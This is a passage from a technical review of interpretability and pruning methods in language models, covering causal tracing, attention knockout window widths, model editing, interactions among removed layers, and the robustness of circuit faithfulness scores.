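In the same study, Zhang and Nanda also corrupted prompts by swapping the subject instead of adding Gaussian noise, for example by changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". They built 145 such pairs, each with two prompts of the same token length. With a window width of 5, the curve had a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak was hard to see when they swapped subjects, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window widths, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

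One likely reason is that noise removes more information than the swap does. The swap replaces one famous building with another, but noise may leave the model without a recognisable building at all. Restoring a window could then raise the probability of "Paris" partly by restoring the general information that the subject is a landmark.

Zhang and Nanda also suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings, and they found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The heads that copy the right name normally give it 0.58 of their attention on average. When they swapped the two names, this pattern held with the names' roles reversed. When they added noise, the heads gave 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide this attention recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

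They don't conclude that the peaks found with noise are illusory, and noise doesn't always give the sharper peaks. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave sharper peaks than noise did, by a factor of up to four. The claim that recall happens at the last subject token is sensitive to the metric, much as the claim about middle layers is sensitive to the corruption method. With swapped names and a window of 5 layers, the effects at the last subject token totalled 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

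### Blocking attention across a window

Causal tracing tests where restoring information brings back the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used attention knockout to find where information moves between tokens. An attention head scores each position it can read and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. The researchers chose pairs of positions and set their scores to minus infinity in every head across a window of layers, which made the corresponding weights zero.

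In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject, or to the other words, which express the relation. They blocked it in windows of 9 adjacent layers in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. They conclude that the last position first collects information about the relation and then uses it to extract the right attribute of the subject.

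Knockout also has a side effect. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so blocking some positions increases the weight on the rest. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the subject and 0.3 and 0.1 to two other tokens, blocking the subject raises the other weights to 0.75 and 0.25. The last position then receives nothing from the subject through that head, and two and a half times as much from the other tokens. This resembles the spoofing that can occur when researchers replace a component's output.

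Another problem is that blocking attention to the first position in the prompt does substantial damage whatever token is there, and the subject often comes first. When Geva and colleagues left attention to the first position intact, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%, so a third of the original drop depended on blocking the first position. The two stages still appeared in the same order.

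A knockout can also miss a real dependence, because information about the subject can still reach the last position through layers outside the window or, inside the window, through other words that have already picked it up. A narrower window leaves more of these paths open.

### Choosing the width

The audio-visual study *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) shows the trade-off most directly. The researchers used attention knockout to trace how sound and video reach the answer in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a 36-layer model. They tried window widths of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 layers on one task, recognising who is speaking. Widths of 1 and 3 gave shallow, noisy drops, which they attribute to information bypassing the blocked layers. A width of 11 gave a drop so broad that it hid the layer where the flow from the question to the last token ended.

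Windows of 7 and 9 layers both gave clean drops. Suharitdamrong and colleagues chose 7 because it kept the end of the drop visible, and because they also wanted to study a larger version of the model with only 28 layers, where nine layers would be about a third of the network. Their main setting covers 19% of the network's depth, and the windows in the two factual-recall studies above covered between 18% and 21%. A fifth of the network therefore seems to have become an informal standard, although windows this wide can locate a function only coarsely.

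Geva and colleagues tried widths from 1 to 21 and found the same two stages at nearly all of them. The exception was in GPT-2 XL, where blocking the relation words in any single layer had no significant effect, but blocking them in wider windows did. Testing only single layers would therefore have missed the flow from those words.

Researchers who choose a window width after seeing the curves usually favour the curve with the clearest peak. This weakens the claim from "this region matters more than the others" to "this region stood out at one of the widths we tried". With six widths and 36 centre layers, they have up to 216 values in which to find an impressive one. The risk is greater for claims about the shape of the curve. If researchers prefer the width that shows where a pathway ends, the apparent ending is partly a result of their choice.

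This concern applies mainly to Suharitdamrong and colleagues' speaker-recognition task, which they used to choose the width and also included in their main results. They found the same route on other tasks, on other datasets and in a second family of models, which is better evidence because they had not tuned the width on those curves. Meng and colleagues moved to ten layers after finding little with single ones. That was reasonable, but it makes their peak evidence about groups of roughly that size, not evidence that an individual MLP block is important.

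Using separate data for the two decisions avoids most of the problem. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, studied how models read values from bar charts. In one experiment they used 100 questions to choose the layer to patch and another 400 to estimate its effect, with no chart appearing in both sets. Researchers can choose a window's width in the same way. Publishing the curves for every width also helps, because readers can see whether the peak stays in roughly the same place.

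### From a window to a single layer

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, compared a window with its individual layers on a different task. They studied Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between answer options, each with a short name and a description. It scores each option at a marker token placed in front of that option. When they moved each name to another option's description, their fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the correct name but the wrong description 66.9% of the time.

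Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14–17 cut this to 16.2%, a fall of about 51 points. Accuracy on unaltered questions hardly changed, at 90.0% against 90.3%. The fall was just as large on two types of question the team had excluded from the search for important components.

Blocking any single layer did not reproduce the full effect. Khan and colleagues infer that the markers read the names redundantly across several layers. However, their results suggest that layer 16 contributes much more than the others, because blocking it alone lowered the rate by 41 points, about four-fifths of the window's effect. They moved the window two layers at a time, so only two windows contained layer 16, layers 14–17 and 16–19. Blocking either window lowered the rate by more than 50 points. Blocking the nearest windows without layer 16, layers 12–15 and 18–21, lowered it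 by about 10 and 15 points.

If removing a window of layers changes the output, at least one of those layers must matter, either alone or in combination with others in the window. The change doesn't show that every layer in the window matters, or that the centre layer does. If removing the window has no effect, its layers may still matter, because their effects may cancel.

When a window has a larger effect than the sum of its layers' individual effects, the interpretation depends on whether the experiment removes or restores information. Super-additive damage suggests that the layers can substitute for one another, like the inputs of the OR gate described earlier. The relation words in GPT-2 XL look like an example, because the last position can probably read them in any of several layers, so blocking one layer has little effect. Super-additive recovery, which Zhang and Nanda found for factual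 recall, suggests that the layers depend on one another, like the inputs of the AND gate. The doubts above about cancellation and the probability scale apply to this second interpretation.

To support a claim about layer 17 in GPT-2 XL, a researcher would have to vary that layer separately. Restoring only layer 17 measures its effect without the others, while restoring layers 13–22 with and without it measures what it adds to them. Both tests take little compute compared with the original sweep, and their results may differ a great deal.

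### Does the traced location show where to edit?

Locating a fact would be useful in practice if it told researchers which weights to change. After their tracing work, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block as a lookup table, in which a vector representing the subject retrieves a vector representing its properties. For example, a small change to the matrix makes the Space Needle's vector retrieve "Paris". Meng and colleagues used the traced region to choose which layer to edit, and the edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

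Hase and colleagues tested the connection one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and traced each one with Gaussian noise, restoring five MLP layers at a time. For each layer, they recorded what share of the lost probability returned when they restored the window centred on it. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing at nine different layers in separate trials. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing locates the fact, edits should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect.

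The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the standard choice for GPT-J, and near zero in most other layers. Across all the trials, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

These figures overstate the case against tracing, because ROME succeeds at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. That leaves very little variation within a layer for tracing to predict, and the 94.7% presumably reflects mostly the last layer's poor results. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Editing success varied more in many of these tests, and tracing still added at most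 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. That maximum came from an artificial task in which the edit had to produce the right answer from the same kind of noisy input that tracing uses.

The mismatch between a five-layer window and a one-layer edit doesn't explain the result either. Some of the methods edited five layers at once, matching the window, and the connection was no stronger. Tracing with ten-layer windows gave nearly the same results. So did an ablation test, where the researchers set the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero across five layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability disappeared.

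In Hase and colleagues' reading, causal tracing and editing answer different questions, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing concerns where the model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt, while editing concerns where changing the weights can alter the answer. An edit in one layer may override what several others supply, so the best layer to edit need not be where the information normally is. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar about the middle MLP layers.

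This also means that successful edits support tracing much less than they seemed to. An edit that works at the traced layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there, because the same edit would probably have worked at most other layers.

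## Removing every possible set of layers: the effect of size and placement

A sliding window tests only sets of adjacent layers. To learn whether adjacency matters, a researcher also has to remove scattered sets of the same size, and there are usually far too many to test them all. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so there are about 226 million ways to remove 12 of them.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, made the problem manageable by removing layers in adjacent pairs, which they call groups. Llama-3.1-8B has 16 groups, so there are only 8,008 ways to remove six. They tested every set of up to six groups in this model, in Qwen3-1.7B (14 groups) and in Gemma-3-4B (17 groups), and every set of up to four in Qwen3-14B (20 groups). Including a smaller test of single layers in Qwen3-1.7B, they tested about 53,000 pruned models. They wanted to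 make models smaller and faster by deleting whole layers, but the results also give an unusually complete picture of how layer ablations combine.

They removed a group by skipping its layers, which is zero ablation. For each set S of groups they calculated

c(S) = loss without the groups in S − loss of the intact model

averaged over the tokens of 16 short passages from Wikipedia. They then measured perplexity on 16 other passages. A loss increase of *c* multiplies perplexity by *e* to the power of *c*.

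Because the main experiment removed layers in pairs, its results can't show how a pair's effect is divided between its two layers. The pattern of interactions was the same in the single-layer test, which covered every set of up to three layers.

### Splitting a loss increase into interactions

Suppose removing group A raises the loss by 0.2, removing group B raises it by 0.3, and removing both raises it by 0.9. If the effects were additive, removing both would raise the loss by 0.5. The other 0.4 is the interaction between A and B.

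Su and colleagues extend this subtraction to larger sets with the Möbius transform. For two and three groups, it gives

μ(AB) = c(AB) − c(A) − c(B)

μ(ABC) = c(ABC) − c(AB) − c(AC) − c(BC) + c(A) + c(B) + c(C)

The second formula gives the part of the three groups' joint cost that neither their single costs nor their pair interactions explain. Say group C costs 0.1 alone, has an interaction of 0.1 with B, and has none with A. The single costs sum to 0.6 and the pair interactions to 0.5, so we would expect a joint cost of 1.1. If the measured cost is 1.3, the three-way interaction is 0.2. For a set of any size,

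μ(S) = sum over every subset R of S of (−1)^(|S| − |R|) × c(R)

Adding up μ over all the subsets of S gives back c(S) exactly. The costs are additive only if every interaction is zero.

The choice of scale can create an apparent interaction, as with the probabilities in causal tracing. If the intact model's perplexity is 10, and removing A alone raises it by 2.2 while removing B alone raises it by 3.5, then removing both would raise it by 6.5 even if the increases in loss add exactly. That is more than 5.7, the sum of the two separate increases in perplexity.

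Su and colleagues summarise the interactions for sets of a given size as a share of the average loss increase from removing those sets. The numerator is the average absolute difference between c(S) and the sum of the loss increases from removing each group alone. For A and B this interaction share would be 0.4/0.9, or 44%. Between sets of two groups and sets of six, it rose from 21% to 50% in Qwen3-1.7B, from 15% to 31% in Gemma and from 7% to 25% in Llama. The single-group loss increases are therefore a less accurate guide to the total when researchers remove more groups. The share combines positive and negative interactions, which have different causes.

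### Critical groups and nearby groups

Su and colleagues call a group critical if removing it alone more than doubles perplexity, a loss increase above 0.69. Each model had between three and five critical groups, usually the earliest ones. The best set to remove at every size included none of them.

Interactions between critical groups are large and negative, because once removing one group has broken the model, removing another adds little to the loss. If removing each of two groups alone raises the loss by 6 and removing both raises it by 7, their interaction is −5. It is therefore risky to predict the effect of removing a large set from single-group effects and pair interactions alone. For four such groups, the single effects sum to 24 and the six pair interactions to −30, so the predicted effect of removing all four is to lower the loss by 6. When Su and colleagues used this kind of prediction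 to choose which groups to remove, the resulting models were between 189 and 226,000 times worse than the model obtained by removing the best set.

Among the remaining groups, pair interactions were positive and weakened with distance. Su and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to this decline. The distance over which an interaction shrinks to about 37% of its size ranged from 2.9 layers in Gemma to 6.4 in Llama, and interactions were small beyond about ten layers. In sets of three groups, pair interactions explained 52–76% of the departure from additivity. Interactions among three or more nearby groups mattered more as the sets grew.

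One possible cause of the interactions is that skipping a group removes what it adds on every input, so later layers receive a residual stream with the wrong average. Su and colleagues tested this by replacing each removed group's output with its mean update, a form of mean ablation, and the interactions remained. For neighbouring groups, the paper gives values of 0.55 and 0.38, apparently with and without the mean update. They conclude that the interaction comes from the lost computation. The control rules out a missing constant as the cause, but unfamiliar activations could still contribute, because a stream with the right average can still lack its usual variation from input to input.

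The share of a group's update that later layers restored had a correlation of only 0.17 with the interactions, compared with 0.72 for distance. This self-repair was another possible explanation for the interactions because, if later layers make up for one missing group, removing a second group nearby might also remove the source of the repair.

The best-supported explanation is that nearby layers do similar work, so each can partly compensate when the other is removed, as in an OR gate. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama, groups of layers with more similar updates interacted more strongly than other groups the same distance apart. But the evidence was weak in Qwen3-14B and absent in Gemma.

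Experiments on layer order also suggest that neighbouring layers overlap. Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, altered every contiguous stretch of layers in Llama 2 7B, whose intact perplexity was 6.2. Running layers 15–25 in random order raised it only to 9.1. Running layers 17–27 in parallel, so that none received the others' output, raised it to 9.3. Removing layers did much more harm, and perplexity rose substantially unless the stretch removed was short. The rest of the network therefore seems to need what these layers add, although they depend only loosely on each other. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that the harm from removing layers is super-additive. If each layer needed the previous one's result, removing one would already disrupt the others, and removing more would do little further harm, making the harm sub-additive.

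### The best block and the best split set

A contiguous block contains as many nearby pairs of layers as possible, so removing one should be especially harmful if removing nearby layers together does more harm than the sum of removing each alone. The table shows how much higher perplexity was after removing the best block than after removing the best set of the same size.

| Model | 3 groups | 4 groups | 5 groups | 6 groups |
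|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 28% | 77% | 588% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64% | 252% | 512% | 447% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 34% | 76% | 190% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 18% | not tested | not tested |

For sets of four or more groups, the best set always consisted of two or three separate runs of layers, and the best contiguous block was 18% to 588% worse.

Some of this gap comes from having more sets to choose from, rather than from interactions. Qwen3-1.7B has ten groups that are not critical, which gives 210 possible sets of six, at most five of them contiguous. The best of the 210 sets would usually beat the best of the five even if the damage from removing each group simply added up.

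A cleaner test is to remove the groups that do the least damage when removed alone, which would be the best possible set if damage were additive. With four groups removed, this set was 33% worse than the best set in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% worse in Gemma. The least damaging groups tend to lie close together, so this method selects an almost contiguous set, and interactions between the groups add damage that can't be detected by removing them one at a time.

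Su and colleagues also describe removing a block as close to the worst choice, which overstates their evidence. They compare the best block with the best set, but sets that include critical groups can be far worse than either.

Contiguity is also easy to confuse with position. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, removing layers 21 and 23–29 of LLaMA-2-7B gave a perplexity of 25.3, while removing layers 7, 9–14 and 30 gave 16.2. Both sets are nearly contiguous, so most of the difference must come from their position. Removing a set drawn from both regions (layers 10–14, 24, 26 and 30) gave a slightly lower perplexity of 14.2. Deeper layers are sometimes safer to remove than middle ones, though. When four layers were removed from Mistral-7B, a deep set gave a perplexity of 8.2, against 9.0 for the alternative.

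### Repairing the gap with a linear map

People who prune models often repair them afterwards. Su and colleagues repeated their search with a repair from a published method called ReplaceMe. For each run of removed layers, the method changes the MLP block of the last layer before the gap. Call that block's output *m* and the rest of the stream *y*, so that the stream entering the gap is *y* + *m*. The method finds the matrix *T* that brings

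*y* + *mT*

as close as possible, in squared distance, to the stream that left the removed layers in the intact model. In most models *T* can then be merged into the block's existing output matrix, so the repair adds no parameters.

With this repair, the best set became a single block or a block plus one other run. Across 18 combinations of model and set size, the best block was the best set overall in nine and within 5% of the best set in 13.

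To see why, suppose three successive layers each multiply the stream by 1.1. One map that multiplies it by 1.331 replaces all three exactly. In general, the damage that remains after repairing a run depends on how much of the layers' combined effect a linear map fails to reproduce, and this can be small even when the layers interact strongly. However, each separate run needs its own map. The method fits every map to activations from the intact model, but in the pruned model a later map receives activations that earlier gaps have distorted. In two models, repairing the best split set of four groups even raised perplexity, from 46.7 to 50.6 in Gemma and from 23.1 to 25.6 in Qwen3-14B.

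For the largest sets, the repair lowered the interaction share from 62% to 36% in Qwen3-1.7B and from 57% to 28% in Llama, but only from 66% to 52% in Gemma. (These shares start higher than the earlier ones, probably because they leave out the critical groups.) The interactions remained when the mean update restored only a constant, but shrank when the linear map also restored a part that varies with the input. At least some of the interaction therefore seems to come from input-dependent computation simple enough for a linear map to reproduce.

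Unlike perplexity after an ordinary ablation, perplexity after repair measures how well a linear map can do the removed block's work. The replacement carries information about the current input, so perplexity may rise only slightly even if the model relies heavily on that work. When Su and colleagues used a search that repaired every candidate set before scoring it, and then left the repair out of the final model, perplexity was about four times as high on average.

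### Fine-tuning after removing deep blocks

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of removing a contiguous block of layers, also fine-tuned the model after the removal. It removed the block whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions, which was usually deep in the network, and then trained the model briefly on ordinary web text. Llama-2 models kept most of their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, until 45–55% of their layers were removed. The limit was about 35% for Mistral-7B and about 20% for Qwen models.

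Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers except the last one. Without fine-tuning, accuracy soon fell close to chance and the loss rose rapidly. With fine-tuning, this method did nearly as well as choosing the block by similarity. So here too, a block that was a poor choice for plain removal became a reasonable one after repair. But they didn't test split sets, so they can't show that a block is the best choice after fine-tuning. When Su and colleagues fine-tuned their own repaired models for 200 steps, the choice of layers mattered less than it had before fine-tuning, but on Llama their search still gave 16–30% lower perplexity than ReplaceMe's block.

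The two studies also differ in what they measure. Su and colleagues removed eight layers from Llama-3.1-8B in several ways and repaired the gaps. Removing the set chosen for low perplexity gave a perplexity of 22.6 but an MMLU score of only 27.0%, where guessing gives 25%. Removing a deep block gave a perplexity of 39.4 but an MMLU score of 67.1%, close to the intact model's 68.4%. A model can therefore keep most of its MMLU score after losing a deep block, even when removing other layers would do less harm to its predictions of Wikipedia text.

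### How data and objectives change the ranking

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, tested this dependence more systematically. They removed seven or nine layers from each of three models with about 8 billion parameters, using seven search methods to choose the layers. They ran each method once to keep perplexity on web text low and once to favour the correct answers to commonsense questions. The methods mostly selected neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the network when the goal was low perplexity, and more scattered layers when it was question answering.

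Changing the goal usually altered the selected layers and the resulting perplexity more than changing the search method did. When the goal was low perplexity, the seven methods selected mostly the same layers on the two Llama models, but their selections overlapped much less on Qwen3-8B. However, when the goal was question answering and nine layers were removed from Qwen3-8B, average perplexity ranged from 61 to 54,071 depending on the search method.

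The pattern didn't hold for average accuracy, which shifted by at most 5.8 percentage points when the goal changed and by up to 7.5 when the search method changed. Kim and colleagues also changed the data and the scoring rule together, so they can't tell which change mattered, and they used one random seed. Their results are still good evidence against treating redundancy as a fixed property of a layer, since the layers that could be removed from one model depended on the purpose.

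They conclude that elaborate searches gain little over ranking layers by how much damage removing each one alone does. The 581% penalty in Gemma shows that this depends on the model. It can also depend on the size of the set, because the damage from removing single layers becomes less informative as more layers are removed.

### A model in which neighbours cost less together

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found the opposite sign in *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*. They built Accordion, a 24-layer language model that lets users repeat none, the first 3, 6 or 9, or all 12 of layers 7 to 18. Each repeated layer runs a second time before the next layer starts.

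The researchers started with all 12 layers repeating and removed only the second pass of chosen layers. The table shows how much the loss rose when they removed these passes together, alongside the sum of the rises when they removed each one separately, in thousandths of a unit of loss per token.

| Layers whose second pass was removed | Sum of separate costs | Joint cost | Joint cost divided by sum |
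|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | 24.65 | 8.07 | 0.33 |
| 10–12 | 19.79 | 3.61 | 0.18 |
| 7–12 | 44.44 | 11.89 | 0.27 |
| 10–18 | 28.65 | 5.01 | 0.17 |
| 7, 11, 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 | 1.01 |
| 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 | 28.47 | 23.83 | 0.84 |
| 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 | 24.83 | 23.20 | 0.93 |

Removing contiguous sets of six or nine layers did only 0.16–0.27 times the summed damage of removing each layer alone, compared with 0.84 and 0.93 times for the two spaced sets of six. Removing more sometimes did less damage. For example, removing layer 8's second pass alone did 9.07 in damage, but removing the second passes of layers 7, 8 and 9 together did 8.07.

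Zhang and colleagues warn that the adjacent and spaced sets contain different layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance. Their tests of pairs suggest that neither the choice of layers nor adjacency is the main explanation. Removing layers 10 and 11 together has 0.47 times the summed effect of removing each alone, but the ratio is 0.97 for layers 9 and 10, which are also adjacent.

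An explanation based on how the model was trained fits the results better. During training, the number of repeated layers always changed in steps of three, so the second passes of layers 7–9 were either all present or all absent, as were those of layers 10–12, 13–15 and 16–18. The model had therefore never repeated layer 10 without layer 11, but it had often repeated layer 9 without layer 10. For the three adjacent pairs tested within a group of three, the effect of removing both together was 0.47, 0.52 and 0.77 times the sum of their separate effects. For the two adjacent pairs that straddled a boundary between groups, it was 0.87 and 0.97 times the sum.

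The effects of removing the trios are almost perfectly additive. Removing each trio separately caused damage of 8.07, 3.61, 1.23 and 0.25, which sums to 13.16, and removing all four together caused 13.38. Every contiguous set of three or more layers that the researchers tested consisted of whole trios, while each spaced set of three took its layers from three different trios. The apparent effect of adjacency may therefore be an effect of which layers switched on and off together in training. Removing one second pass from a trio leaves the other two in a combination that never occurred in training, and removing those two as well partly fixes this.

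This explanation is based on five adjacent pairs in one model, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test it. Training another model with the boundaries in different places would test it directly. If the explanation is right, the pairs with sub-additive effects should move with the boundaries.

The baseline also differs, because a layer in Accordion that loses its second pass still runs once. The damage is therefore small: removing all 12 second passes raised the loss by about 0.013, whereas removing the best set of four groups from Llama-3.1-8B raised it by about 0.9. This difference may contribute to the opposite sign, since a second pass only refines what the first pass has done. But all the pairs in Accordion share this baseline, so it can't explain why only some are additive. The model's training is the most likely main cause, and the two studies don't contradict each other about ordinary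 transformers.

### Collapse past a threshold

Accuracy often holds steady as layers are removed and then falls abruptly. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, offer an explanation for this pattern on multiple-choice questions. They applied the model's output stage to the residual stream after every layer and calculated a decision margin, the correct option's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong options. The average margin started negative and abruptly crossed zero around layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

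They then removed layers one at a time, always taking the layer that changed the stream's direction least. The first layers removed were mostly late ones, and accuracy held up. When the removals reached layers before the crossing, the margin stayed negative all the way to the output and accuracy collapsed. Models with a later crossing collapsed sooner, with a correlation of −0.96 across combinations of model and task, but these combinations are not very independent because they come from only three models.

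Shi and colleagues conclude that collapse comes from disrupting the layers before the crossing. This is hard to establish because many late layers had already been removed by the time the procedure reached the earlier ones, so the cause could be either the position of the last few layers removed or the total number removed. Their separate tests on Llama3-8B provide some evidence for position. Removing only layer 17, which comes before the crossing, left an average accuracy of 68.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 75.9% for layer 19. But removing layer 16 left 74.8%, so not every layer before the crossing is fragile.

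The same tests suggest that the losses are super-additive, meaning that removing two layers together lowers the average by more than the two separate removals combined. The model averaged 75.9% without layer 19 and 66.6% without layers 18 and 19, so removing layer 18 lowered the average by 9.3 points once layer 19 was gone. With only layer 18 removed, the model averaged 73.7%. If the losses were additive, the intact model would average 83% and removing layer 19 alone would lower that by about 7 points, but Shi and colleagues describe that removal as nearly harmless.

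However, accuracy can fall suddenly even if the layers don't interact. Suppose the correct option leads by 2.0 on every question and each removed layer reduces the lead by 0.3. Accuracy stays at 100% after six removals and drops to zero after the seventh, even though the effects on the lead are additive. Gromov and colleagues' results after fine-tuning fit this account, because the loss rose smoothly through the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Without fine-tuning, the loss also rose sharply near that point, so the accuracy measure can't be the whole explanation.

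Repairing the model by fine-tuning doesn't remove the threshold entirely. Fine-tuning partly restored a positive decision margin in Llama3-8B when 12 of its 32 layers had been removed, but not when 13 or more had. Shi and colleagues think the model no longer had enough depth to reach a decision. Longer fine-tuning might have moved the limit, but dividing the damage equally among the removed layers would be misleading. The thirteenth layer would receive the same share as the other 12, although fine-tuning could partly restore the margin until that layer was removed.

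### Dividing a block's score among its layers

The damage from removing groups A and B together is 0.9, but it is only 0.2 for A alone and 0.3 for B alone. Their Shapley values are 0.4 and 0.5, because each group is assigned half of the interaction, the extra 0.4 that appears when both are removed. Splitting the interaction equally is a convention. The interaction is a property of the pair, so no experiment on A alone or B alone would produce these Shapley values.

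A block's score can be divided among its parts without such a convention only where the interactions between them are negligible. In Accordion, interactions were roughly negligible between the four trios, but not between the layers within each trio. In the ordinary transformers that Su and colleagues tested, they were roughly negligible between pairs of non-critical groups more than about ten layers apart. The ten-layer windows used to locate factual recall are too short to contain such pairs.

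For such a window, a first test that takes little compute is to compare the performance drop from removing all the layers together with the sum of the drops from removing each layer alone. If the two are close, removing a few smaller subsets can reveal interactions that cancel each other out. If the researcher repairs the model after removing layers, each subset needs its own repair before it is scored.

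## Retesting a published circuit: how procedure changes a faithfulness score

A circuit test ablates everything in a network except the few components or connections under study, so it removes far more than ablating a block of layers does. Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit in GPT-2 small this way, and it recovered 87% of the intact model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, 2024) repeated the test on the same model and circuit with small changes to the procedure. Some versions of the test gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

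### Six choices in a circuit test

Miller and colleagues describe a circuit test in terms of six choices. The table shows the main options, including those used in the original IOI test and in Meng and colleagues' causal tracing of facts.

| Choice | Options | IOI test | Causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, MLP blocks, neurons, learned features | Heads | Layers |
| Component type | Node, edge or whole path | Node | Node |
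| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled, noise | Mean | Value from the clean run |
| Token positions | All, or only specified ones | Specified | Specified |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Damage | Restore |
| Set | The circuit or its complement | Complement | Circuit |

These options allow several hundred combinations, though some make little sense. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination.

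A node is a component, such as a head, and an edge is the connection from one component to a later one. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can replace one term in the input to one later component and leave it intact for the others. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. An experimenter can also ablate a whole path from input to output, but GPT-2 small has 2²⁴, or about 17 million, such paths even if each attention block counts as a single part.

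Direction and set together give four different tests.

| Input | Intervention | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit's clean activations | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | Ablate the complement | The behaviour survives |
| Corrupted | Restore the complement's clean activations | The behaviour stays absent |

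Restoring the circuit and ablating the complement both test sufficiency, but restoring is more lenient. Suppose head A belongs to the circuit, and head X, outside it, reads A's output and passes it on to the final layer. If we restore A in a corrupted run, X recomputes its output using A's clean output, and X's contribution counts toward the circuit's score. But when we ablate the complement in a clean run, we fix X's output at its replacement value, so X can't pass on A's output.

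The other two tests check whether the circuit is necessary. A circuit that is duplicated elsewhere in the model would pass both sufficiency tests but fail both necessity tests, so one score can't summarize all four results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore reports accuracy twice, once with only the circuit working and once with only the rest of the model working.

### What moved the IOI score

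Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges, but they tested it by ablating nodes, which can be a very different test from ablating edges. If a circuit runs from head A to head B to head C, ablating every node outside it leaves the direct connection from A to C working, although that connection isn't part of the circuit, while ablating every edge outside it removes the connection.

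Miller and colleagues found that the score rose substantially when more of the model was missing, although one would expect it to fall. The median was well over 100% when they also respected the token positions in Wang and colleagues' description. The extra connections must therefore reduce the margin for the right name on balance. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because this version of the test matches the published hypothesis most closely.

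Replacing the missing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with means. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute each mean. Wang and colleagues had used about seven prompts for each sentence template, all with three unrelated names.

These two findings may have the same cause. Recall the component that outputs 5 + *s*, where *s* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If we replace its output with the average of *n* randomly drawn outputs, the mean squared change is

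1 + 1/*n*

With *n* = 1, this is resampling, and the change is 2. The change is 1.14 with seven prompts and 1.01 with 100. An average over a few prompts still contains some of their misleading information, and resampling is the extreme case. If this explanation is right, a larger dataset gives a better estimate of the same mean and doesn't test a different claim about the circuit.

The effect of specifying token positions depended on the circuit. For IOI, the score was consistently lower when Miller and colleagues ignored positions and kept each part of the circuit intact at every position. They also retested a circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak had found in a four-layer model. This circuit fills in the right argument name in a Python function's documentation. It scored low when its components were kept only at the specified positions, which suggests that they also matter at other positions.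 Therefore, no general correction could convert scores from one procedure to the other.

The faithfulness score also depended on the mix of prompts. The IOI circuit scored higher when the correct name came second in the opening clause, as in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", than when it came first.

The choice of replacement value mattered most for a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model left accuracy at about 33%, the rate for guessing. Resampling the whole model from prompts about athletes in other sports left it at 0%, because the replacement activations pushed the model towards a wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling and much higher under mean ablation. The normalised faithfulness formula would correct for the different baselines by subtracting the fully ablated model's score, but the circuit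 would still score zero under resampling. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original study, whose aim was to find where recall happens, not to isolate a complete circuit.

### Averaging before or after dividing

Suppose we test a circuit on two prompts. On one, the intact model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has 3. On the other, the intact model has 0.5 and the circuit has 1. We can average the logit differences first and then divide:

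(3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5) = 89%

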